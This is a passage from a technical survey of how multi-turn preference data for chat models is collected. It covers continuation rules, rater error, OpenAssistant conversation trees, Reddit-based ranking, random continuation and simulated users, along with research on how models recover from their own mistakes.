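Revel and colleagues reproduce a conversation from Anthropic's data in which a user asks about putting bullet holes in a flag. The assistant replies that there must be a language barrier and that the user doesn't understand the question. The user asks again, more pointedly, and the assistant again asks for clarification. One of the final two candidate responses is a muddled answer that begins by giving permission, and the other curtly tells the user to stop asking about the US government. The conversation has already gone wrong by this point, and neither candidate does much to repair it.

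That conversation may come from the red-teaming task, which was designed to produce bad contexts. But the helpfulness task can also produce them when both candidates are bad. Sparrow's raters could flag such cases, and they also judged whether each response that cited evidence was plausible and supported by that evidence. In one evaluation, 61% of the factual answers from a baseline version that always searched the web met both criteria. If failures were independent, two such answers would both fail 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because both answers are likely to fail when the question is hard.

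Raters also sometimes choose the worse response. Bai and colleagues call the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers poor compared with similar projects. Two independent raters would agree about that often if each picked the better response 75% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be right only 63% of the time. In the earlier illustrative model, where 30% of candidates are flawed, a worker who is right 63% of the time would continue from a flawed response 24.5% of the time, so selection would remove less than a fifth of the flaws.

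The workers may have made fewer errors than the 63% figure suggests. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Some disagreements must be about taste, and people probably disagree most when the two responses are similar in quality and the choice matters least.

*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-4 to judge each pair in Anthropic's data four times. It found mislabelled pairs, pairs on which GPT-4 split its votes evenly, and toxic responses recorded as chosen. The cleaned dataset excludes comparisons where the chosen response is toxic, but deliberately allows toxic text in the context. This kind of cleaning removes bad examples of what to say but keeps the situations where a model has to say something better.

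Anthropic's instructions made workers more likely to react to failures. On the task page, which jareddk posted on GitHub in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, Anthropic told workers that if the AI went off-topic or made a mistake, "you can just tell it directly what's wrong in your next message". Anthropic also warned that the AI might invent information and web addresses, and asked workers to check facts if they could.

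Even the weakest preferences, which Anthropic left out of the data, could lead to useful comparisons later in the conversation. Suppose both answers about the 25 cm cake tin had been wrong. The worker marks the weakest preference for A, writes that the arithmetic doesn't look right, and gets two new responses, one of which admits the mistake. The dataset leaves out the comparison between the two wrong answers but includes the one between the two replies to the complaint, which is the kind that teaches a model to recover from mistakes.

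### Kinds of failure that may be missing

The contexts probably contain many unnoticed errors, since a worker who misses a broken link or a wrong figure has no reason to reject the response. The data lack conversations in which someone acts on a response and then discovers the error. A worker who asks for a cake recipe, for example, doesn't bake the cake before sending the next message. In ordinary use, people come back and describe what happened when they followed the response, sometimes days later.

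An unnoticed error could still produce useful data if one candidate response pointed it out unprompted and the worker preferred that response. But models that check their earlier answers may be rare, and so may workers who welcome the correction.

Users' reports of errors are also hard to replace. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without user feedback, and finds that the feedback is a strong signal for improvement. When a model had failed to improve its answer by itself, a language model judge often failed to recognise the corrected version. Any count of failure states that used a language model alone would have the same weakness.

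Repeated errors should be the rarest of the three, because selection has to fail more than once. Suppose a model repeats its mistake in 40% of its replies to a complaint, so a user who gets one reply sees the mistake again 40% of the time. If a worker instead chooses between two candidates and always picks the better one, the repeated mistake enters the next context only 16% of the time. That rises to 28% if the worker chooses correctly in three quarters of the pairs where only one candidate repeats the mistake. The original mistake also had to get through selection, as would a third.

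Users who have lost patience are probably rare in preference data, mostly for reasons other than the continuation rule. Anthropic's workers were paid, made up many of their own tasks, and could change the topic when one went badly, so they had little reason to get angry at repeated useless answers. Filters may also remove some angry conversations. For example, Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded offensive, unsettling, and non-English conversations before counting feedback, which left 223 of their original 300.

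In another kind of exchange, the user complains about a good answer, as some WildChat users did after a correct refusal. Anthropic's red-teaming data should contain few of these exchanges, for the same reason that the wifi conversation never reached an argument about a refusal. A model may then learn from complaints about bad answers that it should always apologize when a user complains.

### Whether models recover poorly

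Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal the pieces one message at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task at once. Presenting all the pieces together in a list lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

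The models tended to guess a full answer too early and then rely on it. GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks fell from 93.0% to 59.1% when the user revealed each task in pieces. A final message restating every piece raised the score only to 76.6%. By then the model had all the information, but its earlier guesses were still in the context.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those earlier responses directly. All five of their models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still did worse when the user revealed the task gradually. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps ranged from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every earlier assistant response with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final response again.

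On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, replacing earlier responses turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come simply from a shorter context. But earlier responses were often useful, and removing them made performance worse on programming tasks and, for DeepSeek V3.2, overall.

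Li and colleagues also tested failed conversations by replacing one assistant response at a time and letting the model rewrite the later ones. In 76 of 157 conversations, at least one replacement led to success. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each conversation got about six attempts. When the researchers ran 60 replacements with large effects three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

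A model that had rarely trained on contexts containing its own mistakes might well behave like this, but there are other possible explanations. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and report that a method based on this idea reduced the drop significantly. Training mostly on complete, single-message requests could also teach a model to answer immediately, regardless of the continuation rule used in its longer conversations.

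The continuation rule could even put premature guesses into the contexts rather than keep them out, if workers prefer a confident full answer to a clarifying question. The simulated users in these experiments revealed information without complaining about earlier answers, so the results are little evidence of how models respond to an annoyed user. To show that the rule is to blame, researchers would have to train copies of one model on data collected under different rules and compare how well the copies recover. Nobody appears to have done this.

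### Training on corrections

There is better evidence that missing examples of correction can harm a model, although it concerns corrections within a single response. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. The blind spot is

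$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

Tsui then counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. In several widely used datasets of ordinary responses, the median example contained none of these words. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

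OpenAssistant, one of the datasets with a median of zero, has conversations that branch instead of following a single chosen response. Corrections can therefore be scarce even when conversations don't continue only with the chosen response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a cause in how models generate text instead of in the training data.

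The large blind spot was also measured on errors that someone else inserted. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may be unable to recognize many of their real mistakes.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained coding agents on runs that included real mistakes made over many turns. These agents read files, run commands and try to fix a bug in a program. A weaker model, the student, starts the task. At a random point in the first 30 turns, a stronger model, the expert, takes over without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the expert found and fixed it.

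The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student's mistakes thus served as context and not as behaviour to copy. For the larger student, with 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, were:

| Added training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
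| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

With roughly equal amounts of data, the larger student fixed 23 more bugs out of 500 when trained on a mixture of corrected and expert runs than when trained on expert runs alone. A smaller student improved by a similar proportion. When the researchers also trained the larger student on its own turns, its result fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, and almost all the benefit disappeared. Preference training avoids this particular danger because it doesn't train the model to produce the flawed responses in its context.

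Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from the expert. They ran each model 50 times on 10 problems, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the distributions. The gap dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then grew more slowly, even though the students had already trained on the expert's runs. With a switch at turns 16 to 30, 32.6% of bugs were fixed, against 31.0% with a switch at turns 0 to 6, a difference within the sampling error.

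The experiment supports training on the situations that a model's own mistakes create, but it involves no preferences or continuation rule. Chat also differs from coding. A typical preference conversation ends after about four exchanges, well before the agents' gap began to grow. A chat model also often has to rely on the user to notice its mistakes, whereas a coding agent can find them by running a test.

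## Conversation trees: how branching is collected and used

A conversation tree stores several replies to the same message, and each reply can have its own continuation. An answer that loses a comparison can therefore still get a follow-up from a user. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the main human-written example, which comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to create open training data for chat models.

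### How volunteers grew the trees

Each message is a node in the tree. The opening prompt is the root, every other message is a child of the message it answers, and user and assistant roles alternate. A thread is the path from the opening prompt to any later message, so one tree contains many overlapping conversations. Volunteers rank assistant replies to the same message, and the most preferred reply has rank 0, according to the OpenAssistant dataset card.

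The website gives each volunteer a single task, such as writing an opening prompt, replying as the user, replying as the assistant, labelling a message or ranking replies. Kilcher and colleagues split the work up so that a volunteer who leaves halfway leaves one task unfinished instead of a whole conversation. The person who writes a follow-up therefore usually did not ask the original question or rank the answers. This should weaken the sorting that occurs when a worker who likes long answers makes every choice in a conversation.

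Suppose one of these trees contained the five-egg cake answer. A volunteer would read the thread and write what a user might say next. Unlike the users in Nvidia's in-filled conversations, she would be replying to the text that contains the bad arithmetic, so she could spot it and complain. But the guidelines ask her for a "sensible follow-up question", so impatient users are probably as rare here as in paid collection.

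Software moves each tree through a series of states. Volunteers wrote far more opening prompts than the project could use, so a lottery decided which ones to continue. Several people review an opening prompt, and if they find spam or unsuitable content, the tree ends there. Otherwise it enters a growing state, in which the website assigns tasks until the tree reaches its target size. *Get Message Tree State*, a documentation page from LAION, which supported the project, lists further states for ranking, scoring and export. Moderators can halt a tree, and the software halts it if more than 25 people skip the task of replying to one of its messages.

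The full release has 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but most of those trees are opening prompts that never left the lottery:

| State of the tree | Trees | Messages | Messages per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10,968 | 92,365 | 8.4 |
| Waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 52,159 | 1 |
| Otherwise incomplete | 3,370 | 16,919 | 5.0 |

### Which replies get a follow-up

The settings changed during collection. The settings that Kilcher and colleagues published allow two assistant replies to each user message and one user reply to each assistant reply, with a maximum depth of five and a target of nine messages. Nine messages are enough for an opening prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). This tree contains three comparisons, one of which follows the answer that lost the first comparison.

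Nine messages could also form a single line of three turns, with two answers at each turn and a follow-up to only one of them (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2). Ordinary turn-by-turn collection has this shape. So the limits alone don't guarantee that losing answers get replies. Whether they do depends on how the software picks the message to extend.

None of the published settings refers to rank. When the software samples a message that needs a reply, it gives priority to those with fewer than two replies, whatever their quality. The list of states also suggests that ranking starts only after a tree has finished growing, in which case the software could not have used ranks to decide what to extend. The order isn't certain, because Kilcher and colleagues include ranking among the tasks in the growing state. Still, low-ranked replies probably got follow-ups about as often as high-ranked ones.

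The totals are consistent with this design but don't confirm it. Excluding the lottery, the dataset has 14,338 opening prompts, 25,332 later user messages and 69,614 assistant messages, so at most 36% of assistant replies have a follow-up. Both nine-message shapes would have two follow-ups for six replies, or 33%, so most replies end their thread because the tree is full. The release records each message's rank and place in the tree, so a researcher could settle the question by counting how many replies of each rank have a follow-up.

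Even if rank played no part, reviewers had to accept the replies first. Three people checked each reply, and the acceptance threshold of 0.6 probably meant that two had to approve it. Writers also earned points when others ranked their replies highly. In a survey of 270 contributors, 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. Many low-ranked replies may therefore be decent answers that ranked below better ones, and a follow-up to one of those isn't a response to a failed answer.

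An early OpenAssistant plan also called for several user replies to the same answer. *Data Collection MVP*, a set of slides made before the project opened to the public, shows a prompt with two answers, followed by four user messages and five more answers. If an answer was flawed, one person might point out the error while another carried on without noticing. The later setting of one user reply per answer loses this variety, which would have helped anyone studying how models should respond to different reactions.

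### Where selection returns

Continuations from weak answers can be lost before training even when a tree includes them. This first happens during moderation, because deleting a message also deletes everything below it. In a balanced nine-message tree, deleting one opening answer also removes its follow-up and the two replies to that follow-up, which leaves five messages and only one of the original three comparisons.

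Kilcher and colleagues mention factual inaccuracy as a possible reason for deleting messages that aren't toxic. When a moderator deletes a wrong answer, the user's reaction to the error and any attempt to repair it disappear too. However, only 3,422 messages (4.6%) were deleted in a sample of 74,781 across five languages. The project kept deleted messages in its records and released the messages it had filtered out as spam in a separate file, so some of this material may be recoverable.

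Selecting threads for training can remove far more. For one model, Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B, an open language model, only on top-ranked threads. This keeps one of the four full threads in a balanced nine-message tree. That thread is the one that would exist if the conversation had always continued with the preferred answer, so the volunteers' other branches add nothing to this model's training.

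Merging rankings can even filter out more flawed replies than letting one worker choose. Three volunteers rank each set of replies, and the project combines their rankings with Tideman's method, a voting procedure that accepts the strongest pairwise preferences first and skips any that would create a cycle. With two replies, this is a majority vote. If each volunteer picks the better reply 75% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. In the earlier example where 30% of answers are flawed, 15.6% of the winners would be flawed, compared with 19.5% when a single worker chooses.

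Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write the assistant messages in its examples, which is a good reason to avoid low-ranked answers. Kilcher and colleagues masked only the user's messages, so their model would have learned to imitate a bad answer in the middle of a thread. Developers could keep such an answer in the thread but mask it too, as Lauffer and colleagues did with their coding agents' mistakes, so that the model learns only from the later reply.

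A second Falcon model used a looser setting that apparently allows the top two replies at each point. It scored lower than the top-ranked model with AI judges (1053 against 1192 Elo points) but higher on a programming test and on OpenAI's collection of evaluations. These results are weak evidence about branching, because only about a third of the second model's 88,407 training examples came from OpenAssistant, and the rest came from five other datasets.

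Reward models are better suited to trees, because they don't learn to write the weak answers in their contexts. OpenAssistant's reward model learns from every pair of differently ranked replies to the same message. Kilcher and colleagues then trained policies on unanswered questions. If these came mainly from the lottery, the policies trained mostly on opening messages, where there is no earlier answer to recover from.

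The weak answers are also mostly human-written. Only 8,576 messages in the dataset are synthetic, and LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* tells volunteers that people acting as the assistant wrote the replies. The project banned users who pasted in text from ChatGPT. A volunteer's poor reply might be too short, badly formatted or honestly ignorant, while a language model is more likely to give a fluent, confident answer with a wrong figure. A model that learns to continue after volunteers' mistakes gets less practice continuing after its own.

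Kilcher and colleagues suspect that human-written replies hurt their reinforcement learning. Their RLHF models did better than the fine-tuned ones on some benchmarks and worse on others, whereas OpenAI had reported uniform gains for the earlier InstructGPT, whose reward model was trained on rankings of model-written answers. They planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers to check this explanation.

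### What full branching costs

With $k$ candidates at each of $T$ turns, a full tree needs

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1} = \frac{k^T - 1}{k - 1}$$

comparisons, and the same number of user messages. With two candidates and four turns, as in the cake conversation, that is 15 of each instead of four. Four candidates would need 85, and eight turns with two candidates would need 255.

The 15 comparisons could instead come from nearly four separate conversations, each with a new opening. That usually gives more varied data. Comparisons within one tree share a topic and much of their text, so each one adds less than an independent comparison would. If $\rho$ is the correlation between comparisons that share an opening and $m$ is the number per opening, then $n$ comparisons carry about as much information as

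$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 15 comparisons in a full tree are worth about 3.9 independent ones, while 15 from conversations of four turns are worth about 9.4. With a correlation of 0.05, the figures are 8.8 and 13.0.

The extra conversations would still contain no replies to rejected responses. In the full tree, 11 of the 15 contexts include at least one rejected response. At the fourth turn, every possible sequence of chosen and rejected responses appears once, including the one in which all three earlier responses were rejected. Whether the full tree is worth collecting depends on how much the developer needs those contexts.

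OpenAssistant's method required many tasks for each comparison. A balanced nine-message tree takes nine writing tasks, 27 reviews and nine rankings, or 45 tasks for three comparisons. Most of this work comes from having people write the messages and check them repeatedly. If a model wrote the six answers, as in Anthropic's interface, people would write only three messages, though each volunteer would still have to read the thread before adding to it.

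Partial branching is cheaper. A project can follow a rejected response for a turn or two and then stop, or branch only near the start. For four turns and two candidates, some of the options are:

| What gets a continuation | Comparisons | Contexts containing a rejected response | Openings per 60 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses only | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Also one rejected response, for one turn | 5 | 1 | 12 |
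| Also every rejected response, for one turn | 7 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Both opening responses, then chosen responses only | 7 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Every response | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The two middle plans each require seven comparisons but produce different data. Following every rejected response for one turn gives three failures at different points in the conversation, with a comparison of two attempts to deal with each. Continuing both opening responses to the end covers only one early failure, but it shows whether a repair in the second turn still holds in the fourth. OpenAssistant's balanced trees use the second plan but stop after two turns.

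Either plan wastes effort when the two responses are equally good. A project could save its extra branches for comparisons in which the annotator strongly prefers one response, since those are more likely to include a real mistake. The branches would then over-represent serious failures, which is acceptable in training examples but misleading if the developer uses the data to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

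PRISM-X and REFUEL already branch without storing a large tree, PRISM-X at the opening turn and REFUEL at one random turn.

### Reddit: continuation as the measure of quality

Comment threads on the discussion site Reddit form trees that nobody designed for training. Anyone can reply to any comment, so a comment can have several continuations, and even an unpopular one can be continued. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft used these trees to train DialogRPT, a set of models that predict which of two comments will get more feedback.

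The three measures of feedback were width, the number of direct replies to a comment; depth, the length of the longest conversation below it; and net votes, upvotes minus downvotes. Width and depth were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but net votes correlated with width at only 0.35 and with depth at 0.33. Under standard assumptions, a correlation of 0.35 means that, of two comments, the one with more net votes also gets more direct replies about 62% of the time.

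Votes on Reddit do select, but only weakly: popular comments tend to grow longer conversations, though Gao and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a comment may upvote it and move on. Questions tended to start longer conversations, while comments with words like "lol" and "nice", which can be pleasant but leave nothing to say, drew fewer replies. A comment with an obvious mistake can presumably also attract corrections, so Reddit would contain some of the exchanges that turn-by-turn collection leaves out.

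A small fraction of threads receives most of the replies, and early comments get more replies than late ones. An early comment may therefore have a long conversation below it because many people saw it, whatever its quality. To limit this effect, Gao and colleagues compared only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other and whose feedback differed by more than a set amount. They also never treated a comment with more downvotes than upvotes as the winner.

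In Anthropic's interface, a worker's preference determines which response gets a reply. DialogRPT reverses this for two of its measures, treating the number of replies (width) or the length of the conversation that follows (depth) as evidence of preference. Models trained on votes predicted width and depth poorly, so the responses people like can be quite different from the ones they continue.

### InterMT and the missing comparison

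Software agents build the conversation trees in *InterMT*, the dataset of conversations in text and images. In each round, they propose ten follow-up questions and keep one to three, then sample more than ten answers to each question and usually keep two to four. Five rounds would produce 32 threads if the agents kept one question and two answers each time, and almost 250,000 if they kept three questions and four answers to each.

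Trees of the larger size are too big to annotate in full, so they have to be pruned. The agents choose answers for relevance and quality, automatic filters check the images, and human annotators select preferred branches. Each of the 15,604 seed questions yielded at least eight conversations, or about 125,000 in total, of which 52,600 remain. At least 58% were therefore removed, and conversations that went wrong were probably more likely to be among them.

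Pruning finished branches can preserve conversations that would be lost by choosing a response at every turn. If a conversation has a poor second answer but recovers well, annotators may keep it because they like the whole, while a worker in a live conversation would have replaced the poor answer before the conversation could recover. A single bad turn could still count heavily against a branch, because the annotators also rate individual turns.

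Neither dataset's main experiments show whether branching improved the resulting models. InterMT trained judge models on the first few turns of conversations and tested them on later turns, and the judges predicted better when trained on more turns. This supports training on longer conversations but doesn't isolate the effect of branching. Comparing OpenAssistant's two Falcon models doesn't isolate it either, because they differ in too many other ways.

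Researchers could use OpenAssistant's released data to test directly whether training on both branches improves a reward model. If the complete trees mostly have the balanced shape, they contain about 11,000 second-turn comparisons that follow the preferred opening answer and about as many that follow the other one. A researcher could train one reward model on the first group and another on an equal mixture of both, with the same total number of comparisons, and test them on held-out contexts of each kind. If the second model were more accurate after low-ranked answers and no worse elsewhere, collecting the branches would have been worth the extra effort, at least for mistakes of the kind human volunteers make.

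## Continuing the rejected response: random choice, simulated users and reweighting

A conversation tree continues a rejected response in another branch, which adds to the cost of data collection. Developers can reach some of the same contexts at lower cost by keeping a single conversation and choosing at random which response stays, or by having a language model write the user's side of unexplored branches. If the data have already been collected, developers can give extra weight to the few conversations that went badly.

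### Letting chance decide which response stays

With random continuation, the worker compares two responses and the software stores her choice as usual, but it then picks one of the two at random for her to reply to. In the second turn of the cake conversation, the dataset would still record that she preferred the six-egg answer to the five-egg answer, but half the time she would have to reply to the five-egg answer. She might then complain about the arithmetic, and the next comparison would show which of two attempts to fix it she prefers.

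Continuing with a random response in some turns makes the contexts worse without making the labels less accurate. In the illustrative model, 30% of responses are flawed. If the conversation continues with a perfect rater's choice in half of the turns and a random response in the rest, 19.5% of the responses in it are flawed. The share is the same when every turn keeps the choice of a rater who is right on 75% of mixed pairs, but that rater mislabels a quarter of those pairs, while the perfect rater mislabels none.

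No published dataset of human preferences appears to use this rule. The nearest direct test is *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026), which used simulated students instead of people to train a small language model as a maths and science tutor. At each turn the tutor writes six responses, each using a different teaching strategy, such as a hint or a worked example. The program tries each response on the simulated student ten times and counts how often the student then solves the problem. If one response does better than all the others, it becomes the training target. The dialogue continues with the top-scoring response half the time, and otherwise with one of the other five.

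This tutor scored 1.68 points higher than one trained on dialogues that always continued with the best response. It also had 1,048 training examples instead of 773, probably because better responses help the student solve the problem sooner, which ends the dialogue. The extra examples could account for the whole gain.

*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) collected 10,000 new examples for a question-answering model and varied the share of its answers that were random guesses. Accuracy was slightly better when half the answers were random, but the share made little difference overall. According to the paper, this small effect is probably because one of the training methods already learned from feedback on wrong answers.

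For tasks with checkable answers, a project can continue conversations only from mistakes. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) introduced the UltraInteract dataset, in which a correct step ends its branch and an incorrect one leads to another turn, where the model gets feedback from its environment and a critic and tries again. The later comparisons are therefore useful for learning to recover from mistakes, but none of them follows a correct step.

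A chat project would probably want to choose at random less often. If it picks the response to continue from at random in a fraction $f$ of turns, with $k$ candidates per turn, the worker must reply to a response she rejected in $f(k-1)/k$ of turns. With two candidates and one random turn in five, that is 10%. A four-turn conversation continues after three of its turns, so about 27% of such conversations would continue from a rejected response at least once. In Anthropic's first helpfulness batch of roughly 11,000 conversations, that would have been about 3,000, without any extra comparisons.

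Search engines have collected data in a similar way. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a week in late 2013 when software randomised what a small share of users saw, producing about 15 million records. To limit the harm to those users' results, the software always included the top candidate and added each of the others with a known probability, which was higher for better-scoring candidates. A conversation can continue with only one response, so using the rejected response means leaving out the preferred one. A project could reduce the harm by drawing the rejected response more often when the worker rated the two as close, but few of the responses drawn this way would be real failures. It would also have to exempt some responses, such as dangerous medical advice given to a worker who might follow it.

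### What the annotator has to put up with

Replying to a response they have just rejected is tiresome for people, so it could make them write less or write carelessly. PRISM-X provides some evidence on this, because its participants talked to all four models whether they liked them or not. On a 100-point scale, they rated the model that received their profile in its prompt 3.6 points below the plain model, but Kirk and colleagues found no difference in how much they wrote to the two. Participants also usually did not write most to the model they liked best. The top model by behaviour matched the top model by stated preference about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

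That is mildly encouraging, but most of the responses in PRISM-X were acceptable, and participants also had their favourite model open in another panel. A worker with a single conversation can't get the recipe she wanted anywhere else.

The worker's next message may also be unnatural because she has read both responses. She might write "I picked the other one", a complaint about the interface that resembles nothing in ordinary use. A project could warn workers in advance, clear the other response from the screen, and ask them to reply as though they had received only the remaining one, but they would still remember what the other said. A worker who has just read that the cake needs six eggs will notice the mistake in the five-egg answer more easily than a cook who saw only that answer. Random continuation would therefore produce too many complaints about errors and too few conversations in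 which errors go unnoticed.

### Judging a response by what happens next

If a user simulator replies to every candidate response, no real user has to continue the conversation after a bad one. The rater, or a program standing in for the rater, can also see how each conversation turns out before choosing, which can reverse the preference.

Suppose a user asks how long to bake a sponge cake and doesn't mention the tin. One response says 25 minutes, and the other asks whether she is using one deep tin or two shallow ones. Suppose also that 25 minutes is right only for shallow tins, which 60% of the people who ask this are using, and that the model gives 90% of people the right time once it knows the tin. Judged immediately, the first response looks better because it answers the question. Judged one exchange later, the clarifying question looks better because 90% of people have the right time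 instead of 60%. The preference can therefore depend on when the responses are judged, even if the context and the responses stay the same.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used this idea to label training data. They suspected that annotators who see only the next response favour complete but presumptuous answers over questions. They used short factual questions to which different people had given different correct answers. A simulated user represented each of those people, answered the model's clarifying question, and received a final answer. A clarifying question ranked higher when more of these users got the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, so the model would not learn to ask needlessly.

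The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these labels and compared them with versions trained on an ordinary reward model's ranking of the same questions. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Labels based on the later answer raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Those models always asked a question first. Versions that could choose between asking and answering scored lower, but they needed about 1.6 turns on average instead of two. The simulated user had the target answer from the start, no people took part in the conversations, and the look ahead stopped after one exchange.

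Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the method to longer conversations and open-ended tasks. For a context $c$ and a candidate response $y$, they define the reward as

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid c,\,y)}\left[R(c, y, f)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a possible continuation and $R$ scores the whole conversation. The program estimates the average by simulating a limited number of further turns, in which GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal. $R$ is a measure of task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

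In one of their examples, simulating later turns changes the preference label. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Response A writes the code immediately but also removes common words and punctuation, which the user hadn't requested. Response B first asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A. When only the code was scored, both responses got zero, because A's code was wrong and B had written none. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, B scored much higher than A.

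The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards. The table compares the version trained on its own live conversations with the original model and with a prompt that told the original to ask more questions:

| Model | Document editing (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
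| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The same simulator played the user in training and in these tests, so the study with people is more informative. Its 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also finished about 10% sooner. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while CollabLLM's rose.

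The training also made the model ask more unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. The gains may also depend on the model. When Wang and colleagues applied the offline version of the method to Gemma-3-4B-IT, maths accuracy stayed at 82.3% and the editing score rose by less than a point.

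People can take later turns into account without a simulator if they judge after the conversation has continued. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several ways of ranking chatbots. In one, workers chose between two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued with the chosen response. In another, they compared two finished conversations. Choosing at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the context better, while comparing finished conversations worked well when differences emerged only after several turns. PRISM-X recorded both kinds of judgement from the same people, and both produced the same ranking of the four models. So judging later may change how people rate particular responses, such as clarifying questions, without changing which model they prefer overall.

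### Better labels do not automatically add contexts

A developer can use a simulated continuation of a losing response to help decide the preference label, then discard it. When CollabLLM's program builds conversations for supervised training, it repeatedly adds the top-ranked response to the history. The ranking takes more of the later conversation into account than a worker choosing on the spot would, but the conversation still continues only with the preferred response. To cover the contexts that follow rejected responses, a developer would have to keep the simulated continuations and collect comparisons inside them.

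*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) continues the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. A simulated client and a coach open with three unbranched exchanges, and the conversation then splits repeatedly until it has 81 endings, each 17 messages long. A language model scores every message from the coach, and later scores count towards the responses that led to them. Each branching conversation yields at most 30 comparisons between coach responses.

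Smaller designs also require many generated messages. Two candidates with three simulated continuations each, looking two exchanges ahead, require 24 messages for one label. AdaTutor needs 60 simulated attempts at each context. Simulation still costs far less than paying people to write the messages, so the main question is how closely the simulated messages resemble what people would write.

### How faithful user simulators are

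In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant from the person's demographics and self-described values and preferences. When the simulated participants held their own conversations with the four models, their overall ranking of the models matched the human one. But they picked the real person's favourite model only 32.3% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. When they read the person's actual conversations, this rose to 40.1%. For comparison, people's own ratings and rankings in the same session agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

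The simulated users also wrote and judged differently. A language model scored the messages from 1 to 10:

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Naturalness of the writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 24.1% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 28.6% | 7.2% |

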